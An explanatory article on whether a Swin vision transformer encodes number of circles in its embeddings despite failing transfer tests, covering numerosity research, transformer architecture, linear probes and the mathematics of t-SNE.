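# Can a vision transformer represent number without using it? The evidence from t-SNE projections

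## Number, embeddings and vision transformers

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to a picture, such as "cat" or "truck". In *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023) trained classifiers of several designs to label pictures of one or two white circles "few" and pictures of six or seven "many". One of them, a Swin vision transformer, learned from pictures in which the total white area stayed the same whatever the number of circles. It did poorly on pictures in which every circle was the same size. The researchers plotted the network's internal activations for those same pictures with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours tend to stay near. The points still formed clusters by number of circles, and the clusters lay in numerical order.

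Kajić and Nematzadeh concluded that a vision transformer's representations could in theory support number discrimination, although the network's answers did not show this ability. Whether their conclusion follows depends partly on psychology, where the test comes from, and partly on how a vision transformer turns pixels into an answer.

### Numerosity and the number sense

Numerosity is the number of items in a visible set, taken as something an observer can perceive without necessarily counting. Three dots and three elephants have the same numerosity. Adults, infants and many animals can judge it at a glance, but only roughly, and the roughness has a pattern. Choosing the larger of 20 and 10 is about as easy as choosing the larger of 10 and 5, while 15 against 10 is harder. Psychologists describe this with Weber's law, which Nieder (2020), in *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case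 Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, states as

ΔI / I = c

where I is the reference number, ΔI is the difference that a subject can detect half the time, and c is a constant, the Weber fraction. With c = 0.2, a subject who can just tell 12 from 10 needs 24 to notice a difference from 20. What counts is the ratio of two numbers and not the gap between them. A related law, Fechner's, makes the felt magnitude proportional to the logarithm of the real one. On a logarithmic scale the distance from 6 to 7 is less than a quarter of the distance from 1 to 2.

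Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, used a design that recurs in the work on networks. They showed each of sixteen babies cards with either 8 or 16 dots until the baby's looking time had dropped by half, then alternated cards of both numbers. The babies looked longer at the number that was new to them, 6.2 seconds on average against 4.7. A second group of sixteen, tested with 8 and 12 dots, showed no preference for the new number. The 8-dot and 16-dot cards had the same average total area, brightness and contour length in the first phase, and the same dot size and density in the test phase. A baby that reacted only to the amount of black ink would therefore have favoured the same test card whichever number it had got used to.

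Acuity improves with age. *No intrinsic gender differences in children's earliest numerical abilities* gives a discriminable ratio of 3:2 at nine months, 4:3 at four years and 10:9 in adults. But the figures depend a good deal on the task. In experiments that Nieder reviews, subjects had to remember a number of dots briefly and recognise it again. For numbers from 4 to 30, twenty adult humans and two macaques had the same average Weber fraction, 0.55, and two crows had 1.42. The human figure is far coarser than 10:9, presumably because matching from memory is harder than picking the larger of two sets. Weber's law is also not exact. In *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, Testolin and McClelland (2020) re-examined the data from two studies that researchers often cite as model cases of the law, and questioned how closely the estimates follow it.

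People can name the number of items in a set almost without error up to about four, an ability called subitizing. Above that, their errors grow with the number. Researchers have long disputed whether subitizing requires a separate mechanism. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues, in *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers in the human medial temporal lobe*, recorded single neurons in neurosurgical patients and found a boundary in the coding near four, which they take as evidence for two mechanisms. Cheyette and Piantadosi, in *A unified account of numerosity perception*, derive the same boundary from a single system. If that system minimises its average squared error but can carry only a limited amount of information, its estimates are exact below a certain number and approximate above it. The circle experiment used pictures of one to seven circles, which fall on both sides of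 the boundary, so it is an imperfect test of the approximate number sense alone.

### From pixels to an embedding

A deep network is a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the output of the layer before. A layer's activations for an image are the image's embedding at that layer. One can treat an embedding as a point in a space with one dimension per activation, where images with similar activations lie close together. The last layer, the classification head, turns the final embedding into an answer. The layers before the head form the vision encoder, whose design varies between networks.

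*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the plain vision transformer, or ViT, which applies a standard language-processing design to images with as few changes as possible. The network first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size used in the circle experiment, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 colour values (16 × 16 × 3), which a learned linear map turns into a vector, also with 768 entries in the "Base" version. The network then adds a second learned vector to each one to mark the patch's position. It also puts a class token at the front of the sequence, an extra vector that stands for no patch and collects information from the others.

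Twelve layers of identical build follow. In each, a step called self-attention mixes information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Self-attention works as follows. From every vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of all positions, scales the results, and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. The output for that position is the sum of all the values under these weights:

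Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query. Because the weights depend on the image, a patch on the edge of one circle can draw on a patch in the opposite corner as early as the first layer. After the twelfth layer, the class token's 768 activations are the final embedding.

Comparing every patch with every other takes much more computation as patches get smaller, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patches. In *Swin Transformer*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021) reduced this computation by restricting attention to local windows. Swin starts from patches of 4 × 4 pixels, so a 224 × 224-pixel image has 3,136 patches, and comparing them all would take almost ten million comparisons per layer. Comparing them only within windows of 7 × 7 patches takes about 154,000. In every second layer the windows shift by three patches in each direction,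 so that patches on either side of an old border share a window. Between stages the network merges each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring vectors into one. In Swin-T, the "tiny" version that Kajić and Nematzadeh used, the grid shrinks over four stages from 56 × 56 positions to 7 × 7, while the vectors grow from 96 entries to 768.

A window in the first stage covers 28 by 28 pixels, an eighth of the image's width. Early layers can register edges and parts of circles, but the number of circles is a property of the whole image and can develop only as the stages merge. By the last stage, the entire grid fits into one window.

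*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet, a convolutional network without attention. It slides small filters, typically three by three positions, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every place. Training fixes the filter weights, so unlike attention weights, they do not vary from image to image. Shortcut connections add the input of each block of layers to its output, which allowed He and colleagues to train networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and of more than 1,000 layers on a set of smaller images. At the end, the network averages over all positions to produce the final embedding.

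| | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base (16-pixel patches) | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| How positions exchange information | Fixed filters over neighbours | Attention over the whole image | Attention within shifting windows |
| Grid of positions | Shrinks to 7 × 7 | 14 × 14 throughout | Shrinks from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7 |
| Size of final embedding | 2,048 | 768 | 768 |
| Parameters | 25.6 million | 86 million | 29 million |

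These differences amount to different assumptions about images, or inductive biases. A convolutional network has built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shape is the same shape wherever it appears. ViT has to learn nearly all of this from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViT was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable ResNets after training on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, and that it matched or beat the best convolutional networks only after training on 14 to 300 million images. Kajić and Nematzadeh trained each network on 400 images per type of picture, so their comparison favours designs with more built in. Swin has more built in than ViT but less than a convolutional network. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal (2026)*, networks based on Swin remain competitive where images are large, as in medical imaging and remote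 sensing.

### Readouts, probes and linear decodability

A readout is any function that takes an embedding and returns an answer. The network's own head is one of many possible readouts. In the circle experiment, the head has two units, "few" and "many". Each computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the network picks the answer with the larger total. Subtracting one total from the other gives a single weighted sum plus a constant, whose sign determines the answer. Swin's head therefore uses only one direction in the 768-dimensional embedding space.

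Researchers can train their own readouts on a network's activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) froze a network and trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the correct label. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers because a probe measures something about a layer without altering the network.

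A toy example shows how a head and a probe can disagree. Suppose an embedding has only two activations, a and b, and that for a picture of n circles a = n + s and b = s, where s depends on how large the circles are. Two large circles (s = 5) give the embedding (7, 5), and six small ones (s = 0) give (6, 0). A head that outputs "many" whenever a exceeds 4 is right about the six small circles but wrong about the two large ones. But a − b equals n in both cases, and fitting a probe to pictures with known counts will give exactly those weights, 1 and −1. Number is linearly decodable here, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations recovers it. If the embedding were instead a single activation, equal to n for half the pictures and to −n for the rest, no weighted sum would give the number, but the activation's absolute value would.

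The readout should be limited to weighted sums because a flexible enough one could work out the number of circles from the raw image without any help from the network. Alain and Bengio point out that later layers can put information about the image into a form that a simple readout can use, but cannot add to that information. In a trained ResNet-50, the error of their probes on ImageNet's thousand categories fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the end.

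*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines decodability for a given model, layer, feature and distribution of inputs. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and constant b exist for which the average error of W · emb(x) + b, as an estimate of the feature, stays within a stated tolerance. Changing any one of these four can change whether the feature counts as decodable. For example, in a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes recovered whether a square held a black or a white stone only 62 to 75% of the time, but whether it held the current player's stone or the opponent's 99% of the time.

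A probe can also score well on an untrained network. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear classifier to the frozen activations of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to pick the larger of two dot arrays. The classifier was right 85.4% of the time when AlexNet had been trained on natural images and 84.5% when its weights were random. Training mattered more on a harder task, choosing the array with the larger proportion of white dots when the other array had more white dots. On that task, accuracy was 60.6% with the trained network and 49.9%, or chance, with the random one.

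A probe is the researcher's tool and is not part of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a review of interpretability methods, warns that activations can hold information that no later step of the computation uses, for instance because it is left over from earlier processing.

### Why researchers test on unfamiliar images

If all circles have the same size, seven circles cover seven times the white area of one. A network trained only on such pictures can answer "few" or "many" perfectly by measuring area, and testing it on new pictures of the same kind will not reveal this. Nieder notes that no single display can hold every non-numerical property fixed at once, so experimenters prepare several sets of pictures, each controlling a different property, and check whether the subject responds to number in the same way across all of them. Kajić and Nematzadeh drew their circles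 in six such ways, or stimulus types. A transfer test measures how a network performs on a stimulus type absent from its training.

Success in such a test is good evidence of an abstract skill, at least with respect to the properties the experimenter varied. Failure is harder to interpret. The embeddings may carry no usable information about number, or they may carry it while the head relies on something else, as in the toy example. The failure may also have little to do with number, since neural networks tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data.

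A vision transformer should not be held to a higher standard than people can meet. In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019) asked forty adults which of two images had more dots, while varying the size and spacing of the dots independently of their number. The adults were right 83% of the time, and number was by far the strongest influence on their choices, but only five showed no bias from size or spacing.

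## The 2023 experiment: ordered number clusters and failed transfer

The circle experiment adapts a procedure from animal psychology called the bisection task. A subject learns one response for a small number of items and another for a large number. The experimenter then presents numbers in between and records which of the two responses the subject gives.

### The bisection task in rats and pigeons

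*A Mode Control Model of Counting and Timing Processes* (Meck and Church, 1983) describes an early version. Meck and Church trained ten rats to press the left lever for food after two bursts of noise spread over two seconds, and the right lever after eight bursts over eight seconds. A rat could solve this by number or by duration, so they then played some sounds that lasted four seconds but contained two to eight bursts, and others that contained four bursts but lasted two to eight seconds. The rats pressed the right lever more often when there were more bursts in the first set and when the sounds were longer in the second. They had evidently learned both number and duration, although the two had always varied together in training.

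The rats chose the two levers equally often at 4.02 bursts. That is almost exactly the geometric mean of the training numbers, √(2 × 8) = 4, and well below their ordinary average of 5. Four is twice two and half of eight, so the result fits Weber's law.

The anchor numbers are the numbers used in training. A psychometric curve plots the share of "many" answers against the number of items. The curve is usually S-shaped in rats, pigeons, macaques, children and adults. It stays low for the smallest numbers, climbs through the middle and levels off near the top.

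The circle experiment is modelled directly on *Pigeons' serial ordering of numerosity with visual arrays* (Emmerton, Lohmann and Niemann, 1997). The birds learned to peck one key after a picture of one or two items and another key after a picture of six or seven. The items were white circles or squares on a dark background, filled or in outline, and their size differed from picture to picture. Over about eighty sessions, Emmerton and colleagues repeatedly introduced new pictures and altered the brightness. By the end, the two groups of birds chose correctly about 85% and 88% of the time. The researchers then tested the birds with three, four and five items, giving no food for any choice. The birds chose the key for six or seven items more often as the number of items increased, passing 50% at an average of 3.41 items. Their choices differed more clearly between two and three items than between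 five and six.

In two of these tests, the total circumference of the circles or their total white area was the same for every number, and the curves kept their shape. Before each test, the birds had four practice sessions with the new style of picture, with food for correct choices on half of the new trials. This practice cannot explain much, because they did well from the start. In the first session with dots of mixed sizes and equal total area, they were right on 93.8% of the new pictures and 93.5% of the familiar ones.

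### Six ways to draw the circles

Kajić and Nematzadeh, both at DeepMind, presented their version of the pigeon experiment at the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting in Sydney in July 2023. They used the same anchor and test numbers as the pigeon experiment, and drew six types of stimuli with white circles on a black background. The last two columns of the table compare a picture of seven circles with a picture of one.

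| Stimulus type | What is fixed | Amount of white | Total circumference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary Size | Nothing; radii of 10, 35 or 55 at random | Larger on average | Larger on average |
| Constant Size | Radius of 20 | 7 times | 7 times |
| Constant Area | Total area | Same | 2.6 times |
| Constant Area (contour) | Total area, outlines only | 2.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Constant Circumference | Total circumference | One seventh | Same |
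| Constant Circumference (contour) | Total circumference, outlines only | Same | Same |

These ratios follow from geometry. If n circles share a fixed total area A equally, their total circumference is 2√(πAn), which grows with the square root of n. If they share a fixed total circumference C equally, their total area is C²/(4πn), which shrinks as n grows. The table's values for outlined circles are for lines of equal thickness.

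Fixing one property therefore makes another vary with number. In five of the six types, a simple quantity separates "few" from "many" without error. In Constant Size, it is the amount of white, and in the two Constant Area and two Constant Circumference types, it is the radius of any single circle. In Vary Size, neither white area nor circle size reliably indicates number, because one circle of radius 55 covers more than four times the area of seven circles of radius 10.

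### Networks and training

Kajić and Nematzadeh tested ResNet-50, ViT-Base, Swin-T and a simple baseline, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two hidden layers of 256 units and no convolution or attention. They report that the MLP has 0.13 million parameters, far fewer than the other three models. That figure is puzzling, since a layer of 256 units connected to every colour value of a 224 × 224-pixel image would alone have 38.5 million weights. Presumably they left the first layer out of the count or shrank the images.

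*Probing Representations of Numbers in Vision and Language Models*, an earlier study of models that handle both images and text, found that language contributed strongly to the structure of their number representations. The four networks in the circle experiment have no language component, so any such structure must come from the pictures, the two labels and the design of the network.

For each design and each stimulus type, Kajić and Nematzadeh trained ten networks from different random starting weights, 240 networks in all. The training set held 100 pictures for each of the four anchor numbers. Training ran for 5,000 steps of 16 pictures, so each network processed each picture about 200 times. The researchers chose learning rates and other settings that brought training accuracy close to 100%, so errors on new pictures are failures to generalise rather than failures to learn the training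 set.

The test used 100 new pictures for each number of circles from one to seven. Pictures of three, four or five circles have no correct label, so error rates can be calculated only for the anchor numbers. For three, four and five, the evidence is the shape of the curve.

### Results on the training type

The first experiment tested each network on new pictures of the type it had trained on. A network made an error if it answered "many" for one or two circles, or "few" for six or seven. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The table shows the average error rate over ten networks, as a percentage.

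| Stimulus type | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | Swin-T | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary Size | 3.3 | 11.8 | 0.4 | 12.6 |
| Constant Size | 0.0 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 18.6 |
| Constant Area | 0.9 | 20.1 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Constant Area (contour) | 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 36.6 |
| Constant Circumference | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Constant Circumference (contour) | 9.3 | 37.9 | 6.8 | 37.9 |

Swin was nearly perfect on five types, and ResNet came close to it. Kajić and Nematzadeh attribute this to the assumptions about images built into both designs. They describe ViT's errors as comparable to the baseline's or higher, which is a little harsh, because ViT did much worse than the MLP on Constant Area but much better on two other types, and performed similarly on the rest. Still, 400 pictures are very few for a design with so few built-in assumptions.

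ViT's errors were also lopsided. On Constant Size, it misclassified 35.5% of the small sets as "many" but only 0.3% of the large sets as "few". A network that could not tell the pictures apart would make both kinds of error. These networks seem instead to have set the boundary between "few" and "many" too low, although the percentages are averages over ten networks and may also hide a few that failed badly.

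Outlined circles with a constant total circumference were the hardest type for every design, possibly because the amount of white in those pictures is about the same for every number. Even Swin classified 12.8% of the large sets as "few".

Many of the psychometric curves resembled those of animals. Swin and ResNet produced S-shaped curves on Constant Size and Constant Circumference, with answers shifting gradually from "few" to "many" across the numbers three, four and five. There were 24 average curves, one for each network design and stimulus type. Four were flat or did not begin and end where they should, including the MLP's curves on both Constant Circumference types and ViT's on the outlined one.

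Kajić and Nematzadeh also tested whether the networks, like pigeons, have more difficulty with large numbers. For Swin and ResNet, they compared the share of "many" answers for every pair of numbers except 1 and 2, and 6 and 7, which the networks had been trained to treat alike. They found no significant difference in 18 of 228 comparisons, often for pairs such as 5 and 6 or 5 and 7. They interpret this as a similarity to animals, stronger in Swin than in ResNet. However, with only two possible answers, the result depends heavily on the number at which the share of "many" answers rises. If a network already answers "many" to nearly every picture of five circles, its answers cannot distinguish five from six, however different the embeddings are. The same ceiling effect limits what one can conclude from the pigeons' choices.

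An S-shaped curve on the training type is weak evidence of a number sense. On Constant Size pictures, the white-area shortcut would also produce one, because three, four and five circles have intermediate amounts of white.

### Transfer to other stimulus types

In Kajić and Nematzadeh's second experiment, most networks did poorly on transfer tests. Those trained on Vary Size came closest to the expected curves but also failed on some types. This fits the geometry, since Vary Size is the only type in which neither white area nor circle size reveals the answer. Networks trained on Constant Circumference transferred worst.

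The networks failed in several ways. Networks of all four designs sometimes gave the same answer, "few" or "many", for every number of circles. The MLP, and to a lesser extent ViT, also produced flattened curves, with frequent errors in both directions. Some networks reversed the curve, answering "many" for small numbers and "few" for large ones. All four designs did this after training on Constant Circumference.

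Kajić and Nematzadeh suspect that white area causes the inverted curves. In Constant Circumference pictures, a single circle has seven times the white area of seven circles, so a network can learn that a lot of white means "few". When white area grows with number, as in Constant Size pictures, the same rule gives the wrong answer nearly every time. A rule based on the size of single circles would instead produce the all-or-none pattern, because every circle in the Constant Size pictures has the same radius and the rule would give the same answer for every picture. Kajić and Nematzadeh did not test either explanation.

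Although inverted answers are wrong, they still change systematically with the number of circles, and swapping the two labels would make most of them correct. An error rate far above 50% is therefore evidence that the network is sensitive to something that correlates with number.

These results are hard to compare directly with those from animals. Meck and Church's rats also trained on sounds in which number and duration varied together, and they still responded to number in the test. But the test held duration at a middle value that favoured neither lever, whereas in the networks' hardest transfers, the property that had varied with number in training indicated the wrong answer. The pigeons passed tests with equal area and equal circumference, but they had trained on pictures that differed in size, shape and brightness. A network trained on a single stimulus type saw far less variety.

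The last part of the experiment is a fairer match. Kajić and Nematzadeh trained networks on five of the six types and tested them on the sixth. More of the curves now had the expected S shape, especially those of ResNet and Swin, but no design generalised to the outlined circles with constant circumference. This type was also the hardest for networks trained on it alone, so the pictures themselves are part of the problem.

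The improvement could come from the variety of the training pictures or from their quantity, because using five types also raised the count from 100 to 500 pictures for each number. Kajić and Nematzadeh credit the variety. That is plausible, because a rule such as "large circles mean few" stops working once the training set includes Constant Size. But they did not train a network on 500 pictures of a single type for each number, which would have shown whether quantity alone explains the improvement.

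### The t-SNE figure

Kajić and Nematzadeh then asked whether the embeddings had structure that was not apparent from the answers. They took the two designs with the lowest errors, Swin and ResNet, passed pictures of a given type through the trained networks, and recorded the activations of the last layer before the classification head. They reduced these with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most, then applied t-SNE and coloured the points by the number of circles. Neither PCA nor t-SNE uses the number labels, so the colours did not affect where the points went.

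The published t-SNE figure shows how a Swin trained on Constant Area represents images from Constant Size, on which it did poorly. The clusters lie in numerical order, and neighbouring numbers overlap more than distant ones. Kajić and Nematzadeh suggest that the head may not use the embedding dimensions that distinguish the numbers.

The figure shows groups for single numbers, which is unexpected given the training. The labels required the network to separate one and two circles from six and seven, but not to separate one from two. A network that encoded only the distinction between "few" and "many" could have merged one and two. The separate groups suggest that the embeddings keep more detail than the task required, or at least that training did not erase it.

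The evidence is thin, though, because the figure shows only one example, selected by the researchers, of 720 possible plots (six training types, six test types, two designs and ten networks of each). Kajić and Nematzadeh write that the ordered pattern appeared more often with Swin than with ResNet, whose groups were generally hard to make out except for one and two circles, but they give no counts. They judged the plots by eye and computed no score for how well the groups separate or how closely their order follows number. They also don't report how many principal components they kept or what perplexity they used, which sets roughly how many neighbours t-SNE considers for each point. Even with these details, t-SNE can distort distances and the arrangement of groups, and ordering Constant Size pictures by number also orders them by white area.

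They also saw no sign that clearer plots went with better performance. This supports their view that the structure of the embeddings does not always match the quality of the answers, but it also means that the experiment gives no evidence linking the visible order to the skill. If order in the plot had predicted success across many pairs of training and test types, there would be some reason to think that it reflected information the task needs.

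A plot from an untrained Swin would have been a useful control for how much of the order is due to training. Later measurements by Cho and colleagues suggest that training may contribute less than one would think. Their linear classifier picked the picture with more dots 86.5% of the time with a Swin-T that had random weights, and 96.4% of the time after the Swin-T was trained on ImageNet. As in AlexNet, much of the information about number is present before training.

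The same measurements help with another gap. Because Kajić and Nematzadeh plotted only Swin and ResNet, their finding about "vision transformers" is a finding about Swin, and the embeddings of the plain ViT, which did far worse on the task, remained unexamined. Cho and colleagues tested both. When a linear classifier had to name the exact number of dots, from 1 to 30, its accuracy was as follows (guessing would give 3.3%):

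| Network | Random weights | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 5.7% | 30.1% |
| ViT-Base | 5.9% | 31.4% |

With enough training on photographs, the plain ViT's embeddings carry as much linearly decodable information about number as Swin's. Kajić and Nematzadeh suggest at the end of their paper that training on larger and more varied image sets might produce a more transferable skill. The ViT result addresses only part of that suggestion, because Cho and colleagues fitted new classifiers to the embeddings and did not test whether a network's own "few" or "many" would carry over to a new type of picture. In vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, how well number can be decoded and how well the model counts can differ widely. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that number was linearly decodable early in the vision encoders, but the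 counting accuracy of seven models ranged from 16% to 84%.

### The argument in four premises

The conclusion that Swin's representations "could in theory support number discrimination" is a cautious one. In their introduction, Kajić and Nematzadeh go further and speak of networks that may need more data or new designs "to use their learned knowledge in new situations". On this stronger reading the network has knowledge of number and fails to apply it. The reasoning needs four premises:

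1. The embeddings of the pictures are ordered by number.
2. Such an order would be enough to tell few circles from many.
3. The network fails to tell few from many on these pictures.
4. An order that the network does not use still counts as a representation of number.

The figure is the evidence for the first premise. Whether the second holds depends on what kind of readout one allows. The fourth depends on what "representation" means, so measuring error rates can't settle it. It is easy to read too much into the third, that the network fails, even though it looks like the safest of the four because it only describes behaviour.

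Swin networks trained on Constant Area made errors on 0.1% of new Constant Area pictures. Networks of the same design trained on Constant Size made errors on 0.0% of new pictures of the type shown in the figure. So neither the design nor the pictures make the skill impossible. The failure was in transfer from one type of picture to another, which may have little to do with number.

A network might succeed on its training type without using number. In Constant Area pictures, the circles get smaller as their number grows, so a network could reach 0.1% error by measuring a single circle. If the network in the figure did this, it never learned to tell few from many by number, which would explain its failure on Constant Size. The experiment cannot rule out this explanation for networks trained on one type. The explanation is less convincing for networks trained on five, because no rule about circle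 size works for Constant Size or Vary Size pictures. Several of the Swin networks trained on five types gave S-shaped curves on a type they had not trained on. So the design can learn, from pictures and two labels, a distinction between few and many that still holds under at least some changes in how the circles are drawn.

It is also unclear how the network in the figure failed. Kajić and Nematzadeh write that it performed poorly, but they give no error rate or psychometric curve for this pair of types. If it answered "many" to everything, its cut-off may have been wrong for circles of that size. If its curve was inverted, its answers still depended on number, but in the wrong direction. Only a flat curve at an intermediate height would suggest that no information related to number affected its answers.

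The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the third premise, that a Swin trained only on Constant Area pictures does not transfer its distinction between few and many to Constant Size pictures. Its answers were almost perfect on the familiar type of picture but went wrong on the unfamiliar type, even though its embeddings appear to stay in order there. This does not show that the network is unable to discriminate number despite having the means to do so.

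## How t-SNE turns embeddings into a two-dimensional picture

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, or t-SNE, as a way to draw data that have too many dimensions to plot. In the circle experiment, the data form a table with one row for each picture and one column for each of the 768 activations in Swin's final embedding. The table has 700 rows because there are 100 pictures for each number from one to seven. The output of t-SNE, called a map, gives each picture a position on a plane.

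In outline, t-SNE finds which pictures are close neighbours in the embedding space, then moves 700 points around the plane until roughly the same pairs are neighbours there.

### Shortening the embeddings with PCA

Kajić and Nematzadeh first shortened the rows with PCA. This method subtracts the average embedding from every row and finds the direction in which the 700 points are most spread out. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping the first k directions turns an embedding x into k new numbers,

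z = Wᵀ(x − m)

where m is the average embedding and the columns of W are the k directions. Each new number is a weighted sum of the 768 activations plus a constant.

Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30 directions in all their experiments, because this speeds up calculating distances and removes some noise without distorting the distances much. Testolin and colleagues kept 20 when they plotted their own number-comparison network. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, kept 50 for measurements of gene activity in individual cells, which researchers often plot with t-SNE.

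PCA ranks directions by how much the embeddings vary along them, regardless of whether that variation reflects the number of circles. If the positions of the circles affected Swin's embeddings much more than their number did, PCA could discard a direction that separates six circles from seven. A plot without visible order would therefore be weak evidence that the embeddings are unordered.

### From distances to neighbour probabilities

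The next step converts distances into probabilities. Imagine picking one of the other 699 pictures at random as a neighbour for picture i, with closer pictures more likely. The probability of picking picture j is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over every picture k except i. The term ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² is the squared distance between the two shortened embeddings. The exponential falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows, in the shape of a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on picture i. The bandwidth σᵢ sets the width of the curve, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

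Suppose a picture has only two neighbours, at squared distances of 1 and 4, and a bandwidth of 1. The exponentials are exp(−1/2) = 0.607 and exp(−4/2) = 0.135. Dividing each by their sum, 0.742, gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. The second neighbour is twice as far away as the first, but its probability is 4.5 times smaller. A third picture, five times as far away as the first, would have a probability of about five in a million. Beyond a certain distance, then, how far apart two pictures are makes almost no difference to t-SNE.

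### Perplexity

Nobody chooses 700 bandwidths by hand. The user sets a single number, the perplexity, and t-SNE searches for the bandwidth that gives each picture this perplexity. It is defined as

Perp = 2^H, with H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

where H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. In the example, H is 0.69 and the perplexity is 1.6. Two equally likely neighbours would give exactly 2, and a single certain neighbour would give 1, so one can read perplexity as an effective number of neighbours. Widening the bandwidth in the example raises it:

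| Bandwidth | Probability of nearer neighbour | Probability of farther neighbour | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.97 |

t-SNE gives pictures in crowded regions a narrow bandwidth and isolated pictures a wide one. If all the distances in the table doubled, the bandwidths would double too, so the probabilities would not change.

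Van der Maaten and Hinton recommend a perplexity between 5 and 50 and describe the results as fairly robust to the choice. But the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used software library with a default of 30, warns that different values can give significantly different results. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, suggest a perplexity of roughly the expected cluster size. For the circle pictures that would be about 100, well above the usual range.

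The choice of perplexity could affect how the number clusters are arranged relative to each other. At a perplexity of 30, a picture's effective neighbours can all show the same number of circles as it does. Only 99 other pictures share its number, so at a perplexity above 99 some of the probability has to go to pictures with other numbers. Kobak and Berens found in simulated data that a larger perplexity brings related clusters closer together but loses fine detail.

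The probabilities are not yet mutual. An isolated picture has nearest neighbours like any other, but those neighbours may have many pictures closer to them. For n pictures, t-SNE therefore combines the two directions:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

These values add up to 1 over all ordered pairs of pictures. The values for any single picture add up to more than 1/(2n), which is 1/1,400 here, so even an outlier has some influence on the map.

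### Similarity on the plane and the crowding problem

For points on the plane, t-SNE uses a different formula. If yᵢ is the position of picture i on the map, the similarity of i and j is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the "t" in the method's name. It falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. An earlier method, SNE, used Gaussians in both spaces and had what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem.

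A plane has too little room to preserve all the distances between points in a high-dimensional space. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a plane only three can. Doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only four. If a map shows the nearest neighbours at the right distance, it doesn't have enough space for the many points at moderate distances, which end up too far out. In SNE, each of these points then pulls weakly on the others, and together these pulls crowd the points into the middle of the map and close the gaps between clusters.

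The t-distribution falls off more slowly than SNE's Gaussian, which gives moderately distant points more space. Before the division by the total, a similarity of one half corresponds to a map distance of 0.83 under the Gaussian and 1 under the t-distribution. A similarity of one hundredth corresponds to 2.1 under the Gaussian and 9.9 under the t-distribution. Close neighbours therefore stay about as far apart as they were under SNE, while less similar points can be almost five times as far apart. As a result, the white space between clusters on a t-SNE map is partly a product of the formula.

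The mismatch between the two sets of similarities is their Kullback-Leibler divergence:

C = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The cost C is zero when every q equals its p, and positive otherwise. It penalises placing similar points too far apart more than placing dissimilar points too close together. If a pair has p = 0.01 and the map gives it q = 0.001, because the points are too far apart, the pair adds 0.023 to C. If the values are swapped, so that the points are too close, the pair's own term is slightly negative. This error still raises C slightly, because the q values must add up to one and a surplus for one pair leaves less for the others. Minimising C therefore keeps close neighbours together and constrains the rest of the layout much less.

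### Moving the points

No formula gives the best positions directly. Van der Maaten and Hinton start with all points in a small random cloud and improve the map by gradient descent, a series of small steps that each lower the cost. The gradient for point i is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

and the point moves in the opposite direction. They compare this to a set of springs. If p is larger than q, the two pictures are more similar than the map suggests and their points attract each other. If p is smaller, the points repel each other. When all the forces on a point balance, it stops.

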